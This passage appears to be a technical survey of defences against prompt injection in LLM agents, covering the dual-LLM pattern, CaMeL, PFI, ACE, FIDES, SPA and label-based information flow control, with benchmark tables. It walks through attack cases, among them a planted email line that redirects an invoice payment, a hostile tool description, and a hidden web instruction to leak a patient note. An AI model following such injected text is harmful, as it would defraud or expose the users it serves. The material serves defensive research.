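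*Engineering the Agent Hypervisor*, a post by Siddique, the creator of Microsoft's toolkit, proposes also using signatures to assign responsibility. Agents sign the tasks they hand over, and if something goes wrong, the system lowers the trust score of every agent in the chain. This could make later requests from those agents less likely to succeed, but it doesn't penalize the stranger who wrote the web page, who has no trust score.

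An attacker could use such penalties to disable an agent by getting it to propose forbidden calls. Under AgentCap's default settings, an agent starts with a score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score each time the policy engine refuses a request. Three refusals in a row lower the score to 0.27, and the system then revokes all the agent's tokens and isolates it.

Paul and Nandy attach a record of the originating agent, its task and the earlier contributors to each signed message. An investigator can follow this record back to the research agent, but could find the web page only if the harness also recorded what that agent had read before it wrote the message.

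## Separating the model that acts from the model that reads untrusted text

Some designers keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses an agent's actions, because signing a message doesn't stop text in it from influencing that model. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages instead. Developers of network software split their programs in a similar way in the early 2000s.

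### How OpenSSH splits a login server

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server needs superuser rights, which are nearly unlimited on a Unix machine, to check passwords and use the machine's secret key. It also has to process data from anyone who connects. When one process did both jobs, a bug in the data handling could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided the server into a privileged parent, called the monitor, and an unprivileged child that handles all the network traffic. Until the user has logged in, the child runs under an identity with no rights, and its entire file system is an empty directory. It has to send the monitor a request for any privileged operation.

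The monitor accepts only requests from a fixed table, and the valid entries change as the login proceeds. At first the child may request only the key exchange parameters and a signature. After that it may request only a check that a user name is valid, and then it may submit a password or another proof of identity. If the child sends any other request, the monitor shuts down. The child can obtain a signature made with the secret key, but no request returns the key itself.

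After the split, about two thirds of OpenSSH's code, including libraries, ran without special privilege. The monitor took about 900 lines. Provos and colleagues found that the design would have limited the damage from several earlier bugs, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have caught. It also limited the damage from two bugs discovered later. A login took 0.777 seconds with the split and 0.775 without it. Privilege separation is on by default, according to OpenSSH's README.

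The monitor itself checks passwords against the database. An attacker who controls the child can submit any password but cannot make the monitor accept a wrong one. The designs for language models copied the split between the two parts but at first had no equivalent of this check.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the split for agents. A privileged model takes the user's requests and has the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that it may turn hostile at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs both models and stores untrusted text in variables. A request to summarise the latest email goes as follows:

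1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the step has finished.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

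The privileged model can pass variables on but never reads their contents. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can confirm that the answer is on the list and then give it to the privileged model.

OpenSSH's monitor can take requests from a hostile child process because it is short enough to audit and accepts few kinds of request. Nobody can audit a privileged model that way, so its safety depends on the attacker's text never reaching it. A mistake in the controller that let some text through would undo the protection. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use. The solution also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting malicious text into a request.

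Two years later, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) described another flaw, found by researchers at Google DeepMind. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model extracts the address. But a line planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The controller will then send the document there because, unlike OpenSSH's monitor, it has nothing to check the address against.

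### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which DeepMind designed to address this flaw. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from.

The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes the whole plan as a program before the agent opens any untrusted data. The program is written in a restricted form of Python that rules out some kinds of loop. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The program can call the quarantined model like any other function and specifies the type of answer it needs, such as an email address.

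The interpreter attaches two kinds of tag to every value. One records the value's sources and the other records who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). When the program computes a value from others, the interpreter carries their tags over to the new value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason. In Willison's example, reading an email is always allowed, but sending one requires a trusted recipient, and the system can ask the user about an unknown address.

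### The invoice as a CaMeL plan

CaMeL's privileged model might write the plan below for the request to pay the supplier's invoice if it matches the purchase order. For brevity, the plan compares only the totals.

```
inbox = read_inbox()
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Extract the supplier's latest invoice from: {inbox}",
    output_schema=Invoice)        # account and total, both integers
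order = read_file("purchase_order.txt")
order_total = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Extract the total from: {order}",
    output_schema=int)
if invoice.total == order_total:
    pay(invoice.account, invoice.total)
```

The attacker's line in the email says that the supplier's account is now 7702 and asks for a copy of the purchase order.

1. The interpreter runs `read_inbox` and tags the result as coming from email. The privileged model has finished its work and never receives the text.
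2. The quarantined model reads the attacker's line. It cannot send the purchase order, because it has no tools and the plan contains no call to `send_email`. Its answer has room for only two integers.
3. The quarantined model returns 7702 as the account and 4,200 as the total. It need not have obeyed anything to do so, since the email really does give 7702 as the current account.
4. The totals match, so the interpreter reaches `pay(7702, 4200)`. Both arguments carry the email's tag.
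5. The interpreter runs the policy for `pay`.

Without a policy, the money goes to the attacker. *CaMeLoT* has a suitable rule for a similar tool: neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. Like AgentCap's check on arguments, this rule would block both the fraudulent payment and the correct one to 1180, and the user would then have to approve or refuse the payment. A policy could distinguish the two payments by looking up the account in the supplier register, which would serve the same purpose as the password database in OpenSSH.

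The reader tags would matter if the user had also asked the assistant to send the supplier a copy of the purchase order. The plan would then include `send_email`, and the attacker could supply the address. If the purchase order's tag listed only the company's staff and the supplier's known address as readers, the policy would block sending it to any other address.

*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL by checking the plan before it runs. It translates the plan's code into a finite set of states, and a program called a model checker searches all possible paths through those states for one that breaks a rule. It would reject the invoice plan before the assistant opened the inbox. The privileged model would then get a description of the failure and could write another plan.

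### What an injection can still change

Let q be the user's request, P(q) the plan that the privileged model writes, and d the untrusted data that the agent reads while the plan runs. The model writes the plan without seeing d. If S(P) is the set of all sequences of tools that plan P can call, whatever data it meets, then

tools called ∈ S(P(q)) for every d.

Injected text therefore cannot add an action to the plan. The invoice plan calls `read_inbox` and `read_file`, then either stops or calls `pay`. An attacker can prevent the payment by altering the total, but no email can add a call to `send_email`.

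The arguments of the calls have no such protection. They depend on d, and the split between the models restricts only their type, so a wrong account number is accepted if it has the right type. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), which presents a framework with machine-checked proofs, models injections against the dual-LLM pattern in the same way. The attacker can corrupt only the quarantined model's answers, but can choose any answer, including one computed from secrets in the query. The invoice plan puts the whole inbox into one query, so an attacker could make the quarantined model return digits from a private email as the account number. A better plan would give that model only the supplier's latest email.

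The first guarantee is also only as strong as the plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL on a task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each kind of instruction the file might contain, so S(P) included nearly everything the tools could do. With the policies off, an attack using text injected into the file succeeded without altering the plan, because the plan already let the file's contents determine which branches ran.

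### CaMeL's results in 2025 and 2026

No attack succeeded in CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) could not fully reproduce these results, so in *Indirect Prompt Injections* they compared the published results with their own runs of an undefended agent.

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
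|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

CaMeL completed slightly more work than the undefended agent under attack, but less when there was no attack, which is the usual situation for most users. For the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Garby and colleagues discuss two injections that succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said. CaMeL's designers did not include this among the attacks it should stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted the attacker's text in the quotation as a successful attack.

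For their own comparison, Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks using two newer models, with the policy checks off and then on. Each agent tried each task three times. Some runs under attack did not finish, so the last column covers only those that did.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
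| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Turning the checks on cut the completed work by almost half. The exact loss is uncertain because there were so few different tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 18 of 48 is about 11% to 64%. But other researchers have seen a similar drop. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a system that enforces comparable policies in the programming language Haskell. On AgentDojo's tasks for the chat service Slack, TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks need data flows "that no secure policy would admit".

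The policies also appear to add little in the table, where they stopped only five attacks. Part of the reason is that most attacks needed a tool call that would never appear in the user's plan. Garby and colleagues found this in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, and in those the fixed plan was normally enough. The other 47 could succeed with tools that the plan already used, so the values passed to those tools matter. Even in these cases, only 3 of 282 attacks succeeded without policies. However, AgentDojo's attacks are a standard set, and nobody adapted them to CaMeL. An attacker who knew that a quarantined model would extract an account number from an email could write a false one into it.

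Two other papers, each presenting a rival system, evaluated CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), using an adapted version of the released code, reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and stopped all 629 attacks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that it completed 30% of tasks and that no attacks succeeded. Both completion rates are far below the 53.6% in the published results.

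CaMeL's performance depends partly on the tool descriptions. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that processes the output before the tool has run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's default descriptions omit the output format, and that both its own tests and the original ones needed fuller descriptions. The paper describes writing these as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

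Estimates of the overhead vary widely. In *AgentSys*, CaMeL used more than seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent (6.09 million against 0.82 million). *ToolFence* (2026) measured 81.7 seconds per task instead of 6.3 and attributes the delay to repeated model calls for writing and running the code. OpenSSH's split, by comparison, added two milliseconds to a login. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to 17 tasks that an agent carries out on screen. Total tokens rose by a factor of only 1.9, but output tokens rose from about 13,000 to 456,000, because a plan written in advance has to allow for everything the screen might show.

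Policies also take work to write and maintain, as CaMeL's designers acknowledge. Asking users to approve the calls that a policy refuses would recover some of the lost tasks, but Willison worries that people who see such requests all day will approve everything. Policies can also act only on what the tags record, and Garby and colleagues found that the tags miss some information that travels through branches and retries.

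### Prompt Flow Integrity

CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan once, whereas *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (PFI; Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model picks one action at a time. PFI replaces each untrusted tool result with an identifier such as `#DATA0`, much like Willison's variables. The trusted agent can use the identifier as an argument or have an untrusted agent extract something from the data. The extracted result comes back as another identifier.

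In PFI, raw text can return to the trusted agent in only one way. If the agent needs to follow instructions in the data, or use them to decide its next step, it can request the text as a prompt. PFI then shows the text to the user and passes it on only if the user trusts it. PFI also alerts the user when untrusted data is about to enter a privileged tool call or the final answer.

PFI would probably raise two alerts for the invoice. The trusted agent needs the result of checking the invoice against the purchase order before it can decide to pay. That result depends on the email, so the user must approve releasing it to the agent. CaMeL avoids this approval because its interpreter compares the totals, and no model needs the result. PFI's second alert would come before the payment and show account 7702 and the email it came from. The same alert would appear if the account were correct, so the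 user would have to notice that the number was wrong.

On a version of AgentDojo with extra attacks that plant false data, PFI completed 61.9% of tasks without falling to an attack. An undefended agent completed 12.4%, or 81.4% if successful attacks are ignored. No attack succeeded against PFI, but Kim and colleagues counted every alert as a successful defence because the user might refuse. PFI gave 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for a system that asks about every tool call. It took 63% longer than the undefended agent and used 91% more tokens.

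Kim and colleagues also examined 108 tasks that the undefended agent completed and PFI did not. In about three quarters of them, the trusted agent had misused an identifier or asked the untrusted agent a badly formed question. Because the trusted agent cannot see the data, it also cannot see why a query failed. In a second benchmark, of file management and other system tasks, it often responded to a failed query by trying more commands, and token use rose by 254%.

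### ACE

A planner that never reads an email still reads the descriptions of its tools, and a tool's developer may be hostile. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, at the security conference NDSS, 2026) demonstrated such an attack on an earlier design, IsolateGPT. A user wanted to compare fares from two taxi apps, and one app's description contained an instruction to leave out its competitor, which the planner followed.

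ACE therefore hides the installed apps from its planner.

1. An abstract planner reads only the user's request, plus an optional note from a trusted source about the setting. It invents the apps it would need, such as a file reader and an email sender, and writes a plan in restricted Python.
2. A concrete planner matches each invented app to an installed one. It judges every pair separately, so one app's description cannot count against another app.
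3. Ordinary code checks whether the plan would send data to an app that has no clearance for it, and rejects the plan if so.
4. An orchestrator runs each app in its own container and checks that its output has the expected type.

When the hostile taxi app returned a sentence of instructions instead of a fare, ACE reported a type error for that app and showed the other app's fare correctly.

The designs differ in what their planners receive, and hence in how untrusted text could reach them.

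| Design | What the planner starts with | What returns to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM pattern | User's request | Variable names, and categories from a fixed list |
| CaMeL | User's request and tool descriptions | Censored error messages, if the plan fails |
| PFI | User's request and tool descriptions | Identifiers, results from trusted sources, and text the user approves |
| ACE | User's request and an optional trusted note | Nothing |

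On the InjecAgent benchmark, ACE stopped the attacker's app from running in all 1,054 cases. In 2,000 trials on a second benchmark, an attacker's app ran three times, each time because it suited the user's task and not because of an injection. With GPT-4o, ACE used a suitable app in 84% of the InjecAgent cases, but neither benchmark measures whether the final answer is right. On a set of multi-step tasks that does measure this, ACE scored between 80% and 100% with the same model. Matching can be expensive because the number of pairs grows with the number of apps. One set of tasks with 26 tools cost 55 cents per request.

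These tests show that injected text did not choose the app, which is the protection a fixed plan provides. They do not measure whether a permitted app received a false value. In the invoice example, ACE would check data flows before the agent reads the email, when there is no account number to examine, so it would have to accept both payments or reject both.

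## Labels on data and what happens to them in a model call

CaMeL can tag every value because an interpreter carries out the plan and records which inputs go into each result. Most agents have no fixed plan, and the model chooses each action after reading everything in one context. A harness can still apply information flow control to such an agent by labeling each piece of data, working out a label for anything computed from that data, and blocking flows that the policy forbids. Working out the label is hard when a model wrote the data.

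### Denning's lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave the method a mathematical basis. In its model, every file, program variable and user belongs to a security class, and A ⊑ B means that information in class A may flow into class B.

This relation has to be consistent with what programs can do. A program that copies a to b and then b to c has in effect copied a to c, so A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C must imply A ⊑ C. If two classes may flow into each other, they are really one class. Any two classes also need a join, A ⊔ B, which is the class of a result computed from both. The join is the lowest class that both may flow into:

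The join of two labels, A ⊔ B, is their least upper bound. This means that A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B, and that if A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C.

A finite set of classes with these properties and a lowest class forms a lattice. When a program computes a value from a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure if

label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) ⊑ label(b).

If b's label is fixed, the system rejects any store that breaks this rule. If the label can change, the system raises it until the rule holds.

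Two classes can have no order between them. Denning describes a system with medical, financial and criminal records, where each label is a set of record types. Medical data may flow only into objects whose label includes "medical". The medical and financial classes are unordered, as the payroll agent and the mail agent were.

### Secrecy and trust

The Bell-LaPadula model of 1973 uses such an order to protect confidentiality. It lets public data flow into secret files, but not the reverse. A process with clearance p may read file a only if label(a) ⊑ p, and may write to file b only if p ⊑ label(b). Together these rules imply label(a) ⊑ label(b), so a secret cannot reach a public file whatever the process does internally. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) presents the model as a way to enforce policies of Denning's kind.

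Biba's 1977 model applies the same idea to integrity. Trusted data may flow anywhere, but untrusted data may not influence anything that has to be trusted, so trusted ⊑ untrusted. Bell-LaPadula would stop the assistant from sending the purchase order to a stranger. Under Biba's model, a stranger's email could not determine a payment.

Combining the two orders gives a lattice of four labels, in which information may flow only upwards:

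```
              untrusted, secret
             /                 \
   untrusted, public      trusted, secret
             \                 /
              trusted, public
```

The join takes the more restrictive value of each part of the labels. If a text is based on a public web page that anyone can edit and a secret file that the company trusts, it is labeled untrusted and secret.

Labels can also list the people allowed to read the data, as CaMeL's reader tags do. The join of two reader lists is their intersection, because only someone entitled to read both sources may read a text that combines them.

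### One label for the whole context

An ordinary program can label each variable separately. When it runs `total = price + tax`, the interpreter can derive the label of `total` from the labels of `price` and `tax`. A customer's name elsewhere in the program doesn't affect that label.

A language model computes each output token from the whole context. If it writes an account number, the number may have come from the email, the purchase order or some combination of the two, and the harness cannot tell which. Every output token may depend on every input token, so the only label certain to be safe is the join of all the inputs:

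label(response) = label(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ),

where m₁ to mₙ are the messages in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes anything more precise as an open problem, though researchers are trying to estimate which inputs really influenced a response.

The harness then adds the response to the context for the next call, so the context's label can rise but never fall. The table applies this rule to the invoice example. Here, the inbox holds only the supplier's email, which counts as public because an outsider wrote it. The purchase order is a trusted, secret file. The assistant may read in any context but may call `pay` only in a trusted one.

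| Event | Label of the new text | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the assistant to pay the invoice | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The model calls `read_inbox()` | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The harness adds the email | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The model calls `read_file("purchase_order.txt")` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The harness adds the purchase order | Untrusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |
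| The model calls `pay(7702, 4200)` | Untrusted, secret | The harness refuses the call and work stops |

The purchase order becomes untrusted when it enters the context because the request for it came from an untrusted response. An attacker who can choose which file the agent opens has some influence over what the agent reads.

Like *CaMeLoT*'s payment rule, this check would also block the correct payment to account 1180. The assistant cannot pay any other invoice or write to a customer until someone clears the context. This is label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until they block useful work. In the extreme case, everything carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

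### Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

Operating systems had label creep before language models did, because they cannot track data inside a process either. In the late 1960s, ADEPT-50 raised a process's label to cover every file it opened. Denning noted that the system, as its designer described it, still let a process with top secret clearance write to an existing unclassified file. University of Washington course notes on HiStar, a later system, call label creep over-tainting and give the example of a web server that takes on Alice's secrecy label when it reads her files. If it then reads Bob's files, it carries both labels and cannot send a page to either of them.

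Three research systems of the 2000s kept one label per process or thread but made it easier to divide work among them. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) introduced event processes, which are lightweight, isolated contexts inside one process. They let a web server handle Alice's and Bob's requests in separate contexts.

*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (2011) uses the virus scanner ClamAV as its main example. ClamAV has to read all of a user's files, and its 40,000 lines of code are too many to audit after every update. In HiStar, the scanner must take on the files' secrecy label before it can read them. The network does not have that label, so the scanner can no longer send anything out. A 110-line program called `wrap` has the right to remove the label and passes the scanner's report to the user's terminal.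 Apart from the kernel, only `wrap` has to work correctly for the files to stay private. HiStar can also make a labelled copy of a shared service for a single request, which leaves the original service unlabelled.

*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes Flume, a system that brought process labels to Linux and OpenBSD. A process must request each change to its label and needs a capability to add or remove a particular tag. The researchers adapted a wiki with 91,000 lines of code and moved its access rules into a security module of about 1,000 lines. The new version was 43% slower at reading and 34% slower at writing.

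An agent's context resembles a process because the harness can observe only what goes in and what comes out. Splitting the work therefore helps agents too, and Pirch and colleagues proposed a version of this in which each tool call gets its own context. An equivalent of `wrap`, the small trusted program, is harder to build for agents. `wrap` does not have to check the scanner's report, because the report goes only to the owner of the files. But an agent paying an invoice has to act on what it has read, and a program that endorsed the account number (declared it trusted) would need some way to check that the number was right.

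### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system designed to limit label creep. They begin with a basic agent that follows the join rule, as in the table above, and has two policies for tool calls:

- Integrity: a call with consequences may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
- Confidentiality: a call may send data only if everyone who can read the destination, such as all the recipients of an email, may read the data.

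The confidentiality policy limits what an attacker can learn through an injection, but it does not prevent the injection. Costa and colleagues prove that tracking labels in this way can protect data that the agent copies into its calls, though not information that an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes.

FIDES adds variables, as in Willison's dual-LLM pattern, but uses them only where necessary. When a tool returns a result, the harness compares each field's label with the context's. It gives the model any field that would leave the context's label unchanged and replaces every other field with the name of a variable. The model can pass variables on or query them through a quarantined model, as in Willison's pattern. It can also inspect a variable, which puts the contents into the context and raises the context's label.

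Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, without comparing it with the purchase order.

1. The model calls `read_inbox`. The harness stores the body of the email in a variable, and the context stays trusted.
2. The model asks the quarantined model for the account number and the total. Both answers become untrusted variables.
3. The model calls `pay` with the two variables. The call itself is trusted, because the model chose it in a trusted context, but its arguments are not.

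The integrity policy above would refuse this payment. However, Costa and colleagues used a looser rule for payments in their experiments. It checked the label of the call and ignored its arguments, so the money would go to account 7702.

If the user also wants the invoice compared with the purchase order, the model has to inspect the result. That makes the context untrusted, which blocks the payment unless the policy has an exception.

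### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with an AgentDojo attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. With GPT-4o and no policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. These counts exclude attacks that the benchmark scored as successful even though a policy had blocked the call, and attacks that only changed the wording of an answer or achieved something the policy allows.

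The perfect score depends partly on how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a company would have to label its data without knowing the attacks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The researchers labeled the transaction descriptions as untrusted but the amounts as trusted, even though anyone who sends the user money can choose the amount. The agent based its decision on a large amount, so the policy let it change the password.

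The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is the plain average of the four settings.

| Model | Agent | Policies | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
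| GPT-4o | FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1 | Basic | Off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1 | Basic | On | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1 | FIDES | Off | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| o1 | FIDES | On | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Label creep halved the number of tasks the basic agent completed. Travel tasks were the exception, because many of them use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks. With policies enforced, FIDES recovered about 8 percentage points of task completion with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, an early reasoning model. The researchers attribute o1's advantage to a better understanding of how to use the variables. GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables' names or failed to query the variables.

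The paper also reports that FIDES's task completion rate is only 6.3 percentage points below the basic agent's, but this figure is for o1 with policies off in both cases. With policies on, FIDES's rate was 23 points below that of an undefended agent. Some of that loss is unavoidable under these rules, because in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks the right action depends on data the agent has to look at first, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

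Completion rates also include some lucky guesses. A version that could pass variables along but not read their contents completed an average of 46% of tasks with GPT-4o, partly because the model guessed. For example, it recommended the right hotel without having seen any ratings. With o1, the same version averaged 20%, perhaps because o1 guessed less.

### SPA

Clearing the context after each request, as SEAgent does, stops labels from accumulating, but many users want an assistant that remembers earlier results. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent saves the account number without its label, a number that an attacker supplied on Monday looks like the company's own data on Tuesday.

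For each result, SPA separately stores the value, its label, and a description of what the value represents.

1. A planner reads the request, the tool descriptions and the descriptions of stored results, but none of the stored values. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step.
2. Ordinary code works out a label for every value in the plan, starting from the saved labels of any stored results. Each tool has a limit on how secret its inputs may be and a minimum level of trust. One argument that is not trusted enough is sufficient to reject the whole plan.
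3. If the plan passes, an interpreter runs it exactly as written and saves the new results with their labels.

The planner cannot try again after a rejection, because repeated attempts could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes. Tuesday's payment would fail at the second step, because the saved account number is still labelled untrusted.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano. They also split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests, so that later requests depend on earlier results. The averages below give more weight to settings with more attack runs.

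| Requests | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Off | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| Single | On | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Linked | Off | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Linked | On | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |
| Linked, with stored values shown to the planner | Off | 65.9% | 66.8% | 0.6% |

For single requests, the fixed plan had already stopped nearly all of the 949 attacks, as it did for CaMeL, so the label checks stopped only four. They also reduced completed work by almost half. The checks rejected about 53% of runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. The 0.2% attack success rate for linked requests may overstate the risk, because AgentDojo counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected their plans.

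Hiding stored values from the planner slightly reduced how often its plans retrieved them. When a later request needed a result that the agent had saved, the plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. If results that the agent never saved count as failures, the rates drop to 80.1% and 73.4%.

The experiments provide little evidence about attacks that lie dormant in memory, which are SPA's main concern. Even when the planner could read the stored values, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks hardly test this route, since they were written for single requests.

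### How much text one label covers

A harness also has to decide how much text should share a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a context is a continuous stream of tokens with no natural boundaries. The easiest unit to label is the message, since the harness already records whether each one came from the system, the user or a tool. But if a tool returns twenty emails in one message, a single email from a stranger makes all twenty untrusted.

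An agent that browses the web could instead label text by the site it came from. These labels distinguish a bank's website from a stranger's blog, but not an article from the readers' comments below it. Ji and colleagues suggested labelling Wikipedia as trusted for SEAgent, which has the same weakness.

FIDES labels individual fields. A mail server can often verify a sender's address, so the harness could show the model the address while hiding the body of the email. The model could then find the supplier's message without making its context untrusted. Girrens and Wang suggest labeling individual fields in SPA too, and setting separate requirements for each argument of a tool. A payment tool might then accept an invoice reference from an email but not an account number.

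The smallest practical unit to label would be a span of text within a field. In the invoice example, the harness would need to separate the supplier's sentences from the line the attacker added, but the email does not record who wrote which sentence. Even accurate labels on spans help only while the harness keeps the spans in separate calls. Once the model reads two spans in the same call, the join rule gives its response both labels, unless the harness can establish that one span did not influence the response.

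## Estimating which inputs shaped an output

The join rule treats a model's output as though it depended on everything in the context, but the output often depends on only part of it. If an assistant has read twenty emails and a calendar, the calendar alone may answer a question about the next meeting. Several research groups have tried to work out which inputs an output needed, so that the harness can drop the labels of the rest. Many systems still take the cautious approach of joining every label. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, joins the label of the agent's context with the labels of everything a command reads. Costa and colleagues also kept the join in FIDES, although they think it may be too conservative.

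### Why a model leaves no trail to follow

In an ordinary program, taint has a precise meaning. A tracker marks data from a chosen source, along with any value the program copies or computes from marked data. TaintDroid, a 2010 system for Android phones, did this while apps ran to catch leaks of private data. Such trackers follow memory locations, registers and values, as Cai, Wen and colleagues explain in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026).

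The same bookkeeping is useless inside a language model because it would mark every output. Searching the output for copied text, on the other hand, misses too much. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a web page contains a hidden instruction for a research agent to reword a confidential patient note and include it in its memo. The memo reveals the patient's cancer and treatment without repeating a phrase from the note.

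An input can also influence a system without causing it to produce any text. For example, a line in an email saying that an invoice has been cancelled may stop a payment, which leaves no tool call to inspect. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that works this way. The attacker fills a shared page with true and invented facts about a man's health, then asks an agent that holds his records to delete the false entries. The agent writes nothing, but the attacker can learn the true facts from the entries that remain.

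### Regenerating from less text

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) start with a prompt x and a set C of labelled documents. They then look for a smaller set that would have been enough to produce the output.

1. The model writes an output y from the full set C.
2. The harness picks a more permissive label L′ and keeps only the documents that may flow into it, a set written C|L′. It accepts L′ if

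   perplexity(y | x, C|L′) − perplexity(y | x, C) ≤ λ.

Perplexity is low when the model finds a text likely, and λ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The harness repeats the test with still more permissive labels until none passes. The model then writes a new output y′ from the smaller set alone, and the harness discards y and returns y′ with the label L′.

The search for a label is an estimate and can be wrong. Perplexity averages over all the tokens of y, so a small change can go undetected in a long text. Suppose an attacker's email changes one token in a 200-token reply, and that token's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.001 when the harness removes the email. The perplexity rises by only 3.5%, for example from 1.50 to 1.55, well within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents. The harness would wrongly treat the email as having no influence.

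The method is sound despite such mistakes because, in the last step, the model writes y′ without the email in its context. The attacker's token therefore cannot reach y′. If the harness kept y and only dropped the label, it would pass the token on as trusted.

This guarantee covers the contents of y′ but not the choice of label, which still depends on every document. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can add distracting text to stop the label from improving. If the documents are secret, the choice of label could also reveal something about them.

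They tested the method with two Llama 2 models, of 7 and 70 billion parameters.

| Test set | Measure | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal records, 14 documents per question | Questions with exactly the right labels, out of 64 | 86% | 86% |
| Pairs of news articles | Labels correctly improved, out of 647 that could be | 57% | 39% |
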